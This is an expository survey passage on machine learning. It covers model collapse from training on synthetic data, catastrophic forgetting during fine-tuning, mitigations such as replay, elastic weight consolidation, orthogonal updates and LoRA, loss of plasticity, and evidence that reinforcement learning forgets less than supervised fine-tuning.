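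Earlier in 2026, *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues) had found the same turning point for averages without assuming a Gaussian distribution. It also showed that treating all data alike is not always best. For instance, a developer who gets no fresh real data does better using only the first batch, which is real.

The result for classification is more worrying. Suppose one rare kind of input is missing from the initial data, and the model guesses its label incorrectly. In later rounds, the model supplies some of the labels for that input and repeats the mistake, while the other labels are correct. A classifier trained to make the fewest errors on the pooled data predicts the most common label for that input. If more than half of new labels are synthetic, there is a positive probability that the correct labels never outnumber the wrong ones, which makes the mistake permanent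 even though real data keep arriving.

This is consistent with the Gaussian theorem, because every real sample affects an average, but a minority may have no effect on a majority vote. A language model trained to match probabilities probably behaves more like the average, unless its developer generates text by always choosing the most likely answer.

Amin and colleagues also describe an algorithm that avoids this problem. The developer still has the previous model, which produced the synthetic labels, so any label that disagrees with it must be real. By learning from those disagreements, the algorithm reaches the right classifier at any synthetic share below 100%. It requires error-free real labels and a known synthetic share, which web data don't provide.

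### A test on images

Turgeman and Tirer tested their predictions on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. They began with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 images in each of eight further rounds, comparing runs in which 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the added images were synthetic. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the internal features of an image-recognition network. Lower scores are better, and the first model scored 33.8.

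The final FID was 9.7 with only real images added and 13.5 with 25% synthetic images, and the gap stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts. With 100% synthetic images, FID rose to 39.7, though the increases got smaller towards the end. As in the Gaussian case, error was higher with a larger share of synthetic images but remained bounded even at 100%.

The 75% runs match the theory less well. It predicts slow improvement at this share, with no floor, but FID fell to about 27 by the third round and was still above 27 after the ninth, even though 7,500 more real photographs had been added between those rounds. A model trained only on as many real photographs as the final pool contained scored 13.8, so the pool's 30,000 generated images had roughly doubled the FID.

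This could be a flaw in the experiment. Each setting was run once, and from the fourth round the 75% models continued from the previous model's weights at a lower learning rate, while all the others started from scratch. The researchers suggest that a better training recipe or a larger model might remove the floor. But a diffusion model, unlike a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data, has errors besides sampling error, and more data may not fix them. If each generator makes the same systematic mistakes, later models will keep learning them from a pool that is mostly generated data.

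### When the synthetic data never improve

A fixed error in the synthetic data is the central assumption of Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who reached a much gloomier conclusion. They studied linear regression, where a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. A share $p$ of the training examples is synthetic, with labels from a slightly wrong rule, and $c^2$ measures how wrong. With a large number $n$ of examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the test error is approximately

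$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data. The second doesn't depend on $n$. A model fitted to the mixture learns a compromise that lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, so its squared distance from the true rule is $p^2c^2$. More data from the same mixture only makes the estimate of that compromise more precise.

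According to Dohmatob and colleagues, even a 1% share of synthetic data can therefore stop a model from improving with scale. That is correct, but the harm depends on the size of the floor. With $\sigma^2=c^2=1$ and 100 inputs, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, which equals the sampling error at a million examples. A 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which equals the sampling error at 10,000 examples. A small share of decent synthetic data would thus do little harm until the dataset became very large. With that many real examples, the best weight to put on synthetic data of fixed quality is close to zero.

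The conflict with Turgeman and Tirer comes mostly from the source of the synthetic data. In their loop, the current model generates each batch, so the synthetic data improve as the model does, and the equivalent of $c^2$ shrinks towards zero. In the regression analysis, $c^2$ stays the same however much data the developer collects. The regression analysis therefore describes a developer who keeps training on the output of one old model. Turgeman and Tirer's loop describes one who regenerates the data with each new model, provided that more data would make the model's errors vanish, which the 75% image runs leave in doubt.

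Dohmatob and colleagues also compare a mixed dataset with an all-real one of the same size. A developer who has run out of real text can't build the all-real dataset and would want to know whether adding synthetic text is better than adding none.

### Mixed data in language models

To test the theory on language, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on synthetic children's stories, used it to write more stories, and trained new models on mixtures of the original stories and GPT-2's. Even a moderate share of GPT-2's stories made the new models improve more slowly as training tokens were added. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but this is an extrapolation. Improvement did level off in small image networks trained on handwritten digits.

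They also compared models of different depths, training them only on the second-hand stories. The deeper models had a lower loss on the original kind of story up to about 10 billion training tokens, but the shallower ones had a lower loss beyond about 30 billion. This fits their theory, in which a larger model can copy the flaws in its training data more faithfully once it has seen enough of that data.

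Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, reported the opposite effect of size, with larger models tolerating more synthetic data. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on five tasks, with up to 50% of the examples written by the models themselves and left unfiltered. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the examples were synthetic, and fell by 8% to 15% when more than 30% were. Mathematical reasoning declined most.

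This is weak evidence for the 20% and 30% thresholds. Most runs covered a single round and none more than three, yet Du and colleagues report that the models' confidence became miscalibrated two to three generations before accuracy fell. They also describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although its best-known experiment used a language model. A fixed threshold would not fit either theory, because in both the harm depends on the quality of the synthetic data and the size of the dataset as well as the share of synthetic data.

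### What counts as collapse

Researchers can agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether a model has collapsed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the average error on real data, and count as collapse a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the output distribution:

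- its variance shrinks towards zero
- whole categories vanish or blur together
- rare cases disappear
- the model produces things that the real data never contained

Dohmatob and colleagues use the eighth definition, a change in how quickly error falls as the dataset grows.

Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data and found that its error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

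Whether a training loop counts as collapsing can depend on how variance is estimated. In the Gaussian replacement loop, the expected squared drift of the mean grows without limit under the unbiased estimate of variance but levels off under maximum likelihood, while the variance goes to zero in both cases. If collapse means unlimited error, it occurs only with the unbiased estimate, but if it means vanishing variance, it occurs with both. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) noted that the field still had no general definition of collapse.

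Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions of model collapse are unlikely in practice, because developers accumulate data, improve its quality and train on more of it over time. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this assessment comes from one side of the dispute.) They add that in the simple word-counting model, the expected number of rounds until only one word remains is proportional to the dataset's size, so with web-scale data it would take trillions of successive models.

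That calculation concerns only the final stage. A word that occurs only once can vanish in the first round, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some rare cases will disappear but consider it unclear how many or how fast. They also note that the results on accumulation mostly concern average error. Turgeman and Tirer have since covered the variance of a Gaussian, but realistic datasets have many small categories that a mean and covariance do not describe.

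### Loops among several models

Text on the web comes from many models, and each developer's next model may learn from all of them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats such a system as a network and traces where each model's data comes from. In its analysis, a model collapses if data reaches it, directly or through other models, from models that receive nothing from a stable source. A model can train on purely synthetic data and remain stable if the model that generated that data learns only from stable sources.

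*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also takes into account the strength of each connection between models. Each model amplifies or dampens a disturbance in its synthetic data, then passes it on to the models that train on its output. If the disturbance shrinks overall as it travels round the network, the models return to a stable state, provided the disturbance was small to begin with. The share of synthetic data that a developer can safely use therefore depends partly on what other developers do.

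Stable models can still become more alike. Suppose each model takes half its training data from its own real source and half from an equal mixture of all the models' outputs. The second half is the same for every model, so differences between models come only from the first. If the models reproduce their training mixtures exactly, average differences between them are half as large as those between their real sources, and the variance across models is a quarter of the variance across sources. At a synthetic share of 75%, it falls to a sixteenth.

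Wei and colleagues tested this with four image generators trained on different parts of CIFAR-10. Variety across the models generally fell faster with a higher share of synthetic data and denser connections between the models. When each model used only real data and its own outputs, variety did not fall as the synthetic share rose, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to unstable models rather than meaningful differences.

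Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, saw language models converge in a similar way. They gave models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrency. In every round, each model read a random half of the pool and added one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. After 60 rounds, a measure of the distance between the models' answers fell from about 20 to about 5, and the answers became nearly identical in meaning. The models' weights never changed, so the experiment shows how models respond to a shared context and only suggests what retraining on that text might do.

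### The synthetic share in practice

Applying any of these results to the web requires knowing how much of its new text is synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer note that reliable detection of generated content is still an open problem, which makes the share hard to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, a thousandth of what all people produce. The estimate is nearly three years old and includes text that never reached the web, so it can't be used to determine whether more than 50% of new web text is synthetic.

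Developers also add synthetic data on purpose. About two thirds of the pretraining tokens for *K2-Horizon* were synthetic. This exceeds the 50% threshold, but that threshold applies to unselected samples from a model's own earlier versions, and developers can verify or filter the data they generate.

None of the experiments described here tracked successive versions of a deployed commercial model, so they offer no direct evidence that such a model has collapsed. Rising benchmark scores are evidence against a catastrophic rise in average error. They are much weaker evidence about rare cases, because a model could improve on every common task while losing uncommon names or minority dialects. Detecting such losses would require repeating tests of rare material on each new release.

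## How fine-tuning erodes older abilities, and how to limit the loss

Accurate, human-written data can also damage a model, because training on one subject changes weights that the model uses for others. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small neural network sums that included a 1, then trained it only on sums that included a 2, and it soon got the first set wrong. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting. It still happens in language models, although some of the knowledge that seems lost remains in the model.

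### Why new training disturbs old answers

Write $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradient of the loss on the new data, meaning its slope for each weight, and $g_{\text{old}}$ for the gradient on some older task. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the two losses change by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{new}}=-\eta\,(g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}),\qquad \Delta L_{\text{old}}=-\eta\,(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}})$$

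A small gradient step on new data lowers the new loss. It also lowers the old loss if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but raises it if they conflict. In a model with two weights, suppose $g_{\text{old}}=(3,1)$ and $g_{\text{new}}=(-1,2)$. Their dot product is −1, so a step with $\eta=0.1$ lowers the new loss by about 0.5 and raises the old loss by about 0.1. Training on new data alone never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so the step can't be adjusted to avoid the conflict.

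Once a model has fully learned the old task, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and this effect disappears. The damage then comes from the curvature that the Fisher information measures.

### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that is only hidden

A model that answers an old question wrongly may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but fail to produce it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to tell these cases apart. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

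To test whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly fine-tuned copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The first half contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Instead, accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken just after the drop, and to 96% in copies taken at the end of the new training. The model had kept most of the facts but stopped using them correctly.

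Palit, Draye and colleagues found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) that a model can even partly recover old facts without any old data. They divided the possible answers, such as cities, into two halves. In the pretraining data, one group of people had answers from the first half and another group had answers from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

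The proposed explanation is based on the questions' shared wording. "The hometown of X is" produces similar internal activity for every X, so a change made for one person affects everyone. Early in training, all the new facts push this activity in the same direction, towards the second half of the answers. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the shift makes wrong answers more probable.

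The network also rescales its internal activity to a fixed size, a step called normalisation, so the part that identifies each person shrinks as the common shift grows. Once the model has learned the new people individually, this shrinkage makes its new answers worse too, so further training reverses the shift. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the later decline.

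Palit and colleagues tested this by averaging the change in output scores across the old facts and subtracting that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

In OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion weights, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. It did not recover when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it. Yet removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This part of the study used only one model, and the two sets of new facts differed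 in other ways.

Other tests for hidden knowledge include rewording the prompt and training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. These tests can show that knowledge survived but can't prove that it is gone, because a better test might still recover it. Whether knowledge is hidden or lost matters to developers because a few training examples may restore hidden knowledge, whereas the model has to relearn lost facts from data that contain them.

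### How much released models forget

These experiments used artificial facts or deliberately narrow training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* used 12 benchmarks to examine almost 30 cases of further training, mostly of widely used public models. After correcting for lucky guesses, it counted answers that changed from right to wrong as forgotten and those that changed from wrong to right as gained.

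It also estimates how much each model could have lost. On a test with $k$ options, a model with accuracy $a$ answered about $(ka-1)/(k-1)$ of the questions correctly without guessing. With four options and 40% accuracy, that is only 20%, so forgetting the answers to 5% of all the questions would mean losing a quarter of those answers.

| Further training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a general model on code or mathematics | Low to moderate, more in mathematics models | Little |
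| Teaching a pretrained model to follow instructions | Low to moderate, most in culture and factual knowledge | Substantial in mathematics |
| Teaching a pretrained model to reason | Mostly low, but higher in culture and factual knowledge | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Teaching an instruction-following model to reason, with little data | Low | Low |
| The same, with much more data | Mixed, high in models trained narrowly on code | Mixed |

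Larger models generally forgot less. The study groups SFT and RL together because it found similar patterns for both, although experiments that compare them directly often find a difference. In the same study, averaging a model's weights with those of the model it came from did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Some of the losses were changes in answer format. Coding models sometimes put their answers inside code, and some gave the number when the test asked for the letter beside it. The study counts these as forgetting, though the models may well have kept the knowledge.

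Overall, the losses were much smaller than in many academic experiments on training a model on one task after another. Developers of released models probably use broader data and run many tests before release, so these results may not apply to fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

### Words missing from the new data

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights responsible for forgetting. For each token, a language model has an output embedding, a list of weights that it combines with its internal state $h$ to score that token as the next one. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for the output embedding of token $t$ is

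$$\left(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\right)h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to $t$, and the second term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. When a model trains on Korean text, an English word may never be the correct token. Its gradient is then always $p_th$, and every step lowers its score a little.

Since $p_t$ is tiny, plain gradient descent would barely move these weights. But most developers use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight:

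$$\text{step}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt v$ is the gradient's typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. For a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$, both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are $10^{-7}$, so the step is about $0.91\,\eta$. A gradient a thousand times larger gives almost the same step. Adam can therefore change a weight a lot even when its gradient is tiny, as long as the gradient is consistent. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ cuts the step for the smaller gradient to about $0.001\,\eta$.

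To test this explanation, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time while training models on Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. Freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without reducing how much the models learned. Freezing a similar number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings, prevented only 0.4% to 12%.

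Han and colleagues then raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone and trained eight models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean. In seven stable settings, this removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting, and the models learned about as much Korean as before. The smallest model was unstable at the learning rate that was best for learning Korean, so they left it out of that range. Across six runs of a model with 410 million weights, the reduction varied from 5% to 47%, and two runs learned noticeably less Korean.

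Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting how many tokens in the old text are rare in the new data. In one model, 34% of the tokens in the old test text were rare in new mathematics data, and training on that data raised the loss on the old text by 0.04. The figures were 56% and 0.08 for code, and 63% and 0.66 for Korean. The count correctly ranked the datasets by forgetting in all three models where Han and colleagues compared them, but it did not predict how much a new model would forget.

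Raising $\epsilon$ helped much less when the new data contained few unfamiliar words. With English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Most of the forgetting came from other parts of the network, where the same weights hold both old abilities and new learning, so slowing changes to those weights can also slow learning of the new task.

The change to $\epsilon$ also has to be in place during training. When Han and colleagues tried to remove the drift from the output embeddings after training, they recovered less than 5% of the loss, because other changes in these embeddings had compensated for the drift. Palit and colleagues had more success with edits after training, but they edited the body of the network and measured recall of individual facts.

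### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, which gives the loss the missing term for old tasks:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{old}}$$

$\lambda$ controls how much the old examples count. Replay requires extra computation and either the original data, which most developers do not publish, or a substitute.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They penalised the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on text that the original model had generated. This almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge.

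Public data from another developer worked equally well with the same KL penalty. But ordinary next-token training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest that next-token training forced the model to learn an unfamiliar distribution, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that a poor match can do harm. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on a mixture of 17% medical and 83% general data. With eight public datasets as the general part, its average score on four tests fell from 39.0 to between 35.9 and 38.8. The score was 39.2 with their own method, in which they had the model generate likely user requests, collected answers from three models and kept the best. They did not report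 a run on medical data alone, so it is unclear whether the public datasets were better or worse than no replay.

In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in a row. Without replay, meaning no questions from old tasks were mixed into the new training data, a Qwen2.5 model lost an average of 13.9 points on the earlier tasks. Adding old questions with their original answers, in an amount equal to 1% of the new data, cut the loss to 4.3 points. Using the model's own best answers to old questions instead cut it to 2.3 points.

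But these figures need replication. In the runs without replay and with the original answers, the published scores for two Qwen models differ by exactly 0.40 points on most tasks, which would be a remarkable coincidence for separately trained models.

The timing of replay seems to matter less than its content. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) replayed examples at growing intervals, prioritizing those most at risk of being forgotten by their formula's estimate. Across three models and a sequence of three tasks, this gave an average score 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than replay at fixed intervals.

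Replay protects only the knowledge and abilities that its examples use. Text generated by the model will contain few examples of rare subjects, as also happens in model collapse, where models are trained repeatedly on generated text. The KL penalty reduces this problem because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including rare ones, but it cannot protect knowledge about a subject that never appears in the generated text.

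A model may also lack the capacity to store new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight, it could store at most about 3 megabytes. With a strong KL penalty, it couldn't learn Spanish to the target level, and with a weak one, it learned Spanish but forgot much of its English. Models with more spare capacity learned Spanish and retained their English.

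### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces old examples with a penalty on changing important weights:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training, and $F_i$ is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the penalty in terms of probability. The old data make some weight values more plausible than others. EWC approximates this distribution with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for sensitive weights and wide for the rest. The penalty is quadratic because the negative logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic.

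Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, with $F_1=100$ and $F_2=1$. The new task requires them to add up to 0.1, with the loss

$$L_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-0.1)^2$$

Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to 0.05. The damage to old outputs is about $\tfrac12(100\times0.05^2+0.05^2)=0.126$. With $\lambda=0.01$, EWC settles at $\theta_1\approx0.001$ and $\theta_2\approx0.098$. The sum is 0.099, so the model has almost solved the new task, but the damage is only 0.005. With $\lambda=1$, the sum stops at 0.05, halfway to the target.

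This works because the second weight can substitute for the first. If the new task required $\theta_1$ itself to be 0.1, EWC with $\lambda=0.01$ would leave it at 0.05, and a weaker penalty would allow more damage.

EWC can also misjudge damage because it uses only the diagonal of the matrix. Suppose both diagonal entries of the full matrix are 100 and both off-diagonal entries are 99. Moving both weights by 0.1 in the same direction does 1.99 of damage, while moving them in opposite directions does only 0.01. EWC estimates the damage as 1 in both cases, so it penalizes the two moves equally even though the first does 199 times as much damage.

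EWC requires the developer to store the old weights and an importance value for each, and to have data for estimating $F$. Han and colleagues left EWC out of their comparison because they assumed no access to the original data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) estimated $F$ from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects. MMLU is a practical substitute for the original data, but using it may give low importance to weights that matter for abilities outside the exam, such as holding a conversation.

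The same matrix can guide the choice of training data. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how much each candidate text would change the weights in directions that affect old outputs, and how much in directions that have little effect on them.

### Orthogonal updates

Instead of penalising harmful changes, a developer can remove them from the gradient. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are perpendicular directions that matter for old tasks, the corrected gradient is

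$$g'=g_{\text{new}}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot v_k}{\|v_k\|^2}\,v_k$$

In the earlier two-weight example, $g_{\text{new}}$ was $(-1,2)$ and the old task's gradient was $(3,1)$. Protecting only the old gradient's direction gives $g'=(-0.7,\,2.1)$. To first order, a step with $\eta=0.1$ now leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by 0.49, almost as much as the original 0.5. When the two gradients are nearly parallel, the new loss falls much less because little of the new gradient remains.

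*Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2025) found that the protected directions become outdated as fine-tuning continues. In a Llama model, the gradient for a given example pointed less and less in its original direction. Methods that record the directions only once, including EWC, therefore guard against the wrong changes.

The method keeps updating the directions using only the current task's data, on the assumption that all tasks share most of the same underlying directions. On a long sequence of tasks, it scored 73.4, modestly higher than the 71.9 for O-LoRA, an earlier method with fixed directions. It only records directions from the tasks in the fine-tuning sequence, so it does not explicitly protect what the model learned in pretraining.

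### LoRA, frozen layers and lower learning rates

LoRA needs no old data, but the evidence on whether it reduces forgetting is mixed. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning cut its average on four general tests from 62% to 14%, and its coding score to zero. With LoRA, the average stayed at 62%, and accuracy on the new task was 86.6%, compared with 89.0% for full fine-tuning. The fall to 14% probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost, because a model trained only to give short answers may have stopped producing code in the required form.

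Marek and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned a small model on mathematics. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. However, they used the same low learning rate for both, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

Han and colleagues taught a Qwen model Korean, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. LoRA then reduced forgetting by 12% but also reduced learning by 27%. Most of the protection came from leaving the output embeddings frozen, as LoRA does by default. Training those embeddings at LoRA's higher learning rate increased forgetting 23-fold.

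Freezing whole layers gives similarly inconsistent results. In the biography experiments by Zheng and colleagues, freezing the layers nearest the input raised accuracy on the old task after the new training from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that didn't use old data reached at most 22%. But when Han and colleagues tried freezing layers while training on Korean, the model learned less and forgot more. A developer would need to know where the new data will cause damage before choosing which layers to freeze.

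Huang and colleagues also tried undoing part of the change after training. They chose which weight changes to keep by favouring those that were large in absolute terms and penalising those that were large relative to the original weight, then reset the other weights to their original values. The resulting model's general average was 62.4%, and its accuracy on the new task was 89.7%. The method needs only a copy of the original weights. But because it restores most of those weights directly, it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model had kept the old abilities in a hidden form.

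A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but the model takes longer to reach the same performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues found that, at low rates, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed without further reducing forgetting. Adding replay let them use a high rate with little forgetting.

A low learning rate doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its older abilities. Zheng and colleagues used a rate of only 0.000005, and accuracy on the old questions still collapsed within 150 steps. Palit and colleagues found that higher rates made the temporary collapse deeper, so measurements early in training may exaggerate the permanent loss from a high rate.

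### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues drew wide attention to it with *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. In their experiments, image-recognition networks developed the problem after long training on changing data, and smaller networks developed it sooner. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, periodically resets units that have become nearly inactive.

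Researchers have since found the same problem in small language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After each cycle of eight, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

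At first, learning other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster. Eventually every model learned it more slowly than it had at its best. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was small, and for a while a declining model could still learn Vietnamese faster than it had after the first cycle. The three smallest models also declined when the researchers mixed all eight languages together from the start, so the decline doesn't require sudden changes of task.

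The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.827}$$

$P$ is the number of weights excluding the embeddings, and $T$ is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times larger can therefore train on about 6.7 times as much text before it declines. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula gives a limit of 1.8 trillion tokens. This is close to an earlier result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), where models of that size performed worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than about 2 trillion tokens.

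For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the formula gives roughly 240 trillion tokens, about 14 times the length of its pretraining and midtraining. That model is more than a thousand times larger than any in the experiment, so the estimate is very uncertain.

The cause of lost plasticity is also unknown. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in a smaller model, the share of inactive units stopped rising early while the model's ability to learn kept declining, so inactivity cannot be the whole explanation. Limited capacity does not fully explain the loss either. The saturated models that Marek and colleagues studied could still reach the target loss on Spanish if they were allowed to forget English, whereas a model that has lost plasticity learns more slowly even when nothing protects its old knowledge.

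## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Most of the forgetting described so far came from training models on fixed text or example answers. Several research groups have found that RL does much less damage to older abilities, but they disagree about why. If the protection comes from RL itself, a developer has to generate and score answers throughout training to get it. If it comes from something that often accompanies RL, such as smaller steps, SFT could provide the same protection at a lower cost.

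### The evidence for RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL on four new tasks. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They used the same prompts for both methods. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following.

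A method can seem to forget little because it has learned little. To rule this out, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept more of their old abilities. Their scores on old tasks barely changed as they improved on the new one, while the SFT models' scores fell. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on old tasks.

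To look for the cause, the team built a toy task that took little enough compute to repeat many times. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so many different output distributions could score perfectly. RL let the network settle on any of these, while SFT trained it on one arbitrary choice.

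Forgetting followed a single curve when they plotted it against the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), whichever method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. Other measures did worse in the toy task:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL, original model first | 0.96 |
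| KL, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight change, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

The weak result for Fisher information is surprising, because the researchers computed the measure on the old task. But full training probably changed this network too much for the approximation to hold.

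The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues controlled the labels used for SFT. They calculated which perfectly accurate labelling of the digits was closest in KL divergence to the original network, then trained a network on those labels with SFT. It forgot less than the networks trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. At least in this task, retention depended on which answers the network learned to give, and SFT could retain as much as RL when those answers were well chosen.

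### Why a model's own answers stay close to it

RL's advantage could come from training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) or from making wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these explanations on the chemistry task. A version of RL that learned only from the model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that contrasted right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT. The protection against forgetting therefore seemed to come from on-policy data rather than from making wrong answers less likely.

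A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The original model gives them with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%. If the training program samples from the model and keeps only the correct answers, 80% of those are A and 20% are B. A model that learns this mixture is always right, and its divergence from the original, with the new model first, is

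$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1}=\log 2\approx0.69$$

Training on a demonstrator who always writes B would make the model just as accurate, but the divergence would be $\log(1/0.1)\approx2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers gives the smallest divergence possible for a model that is always right. Filtering multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

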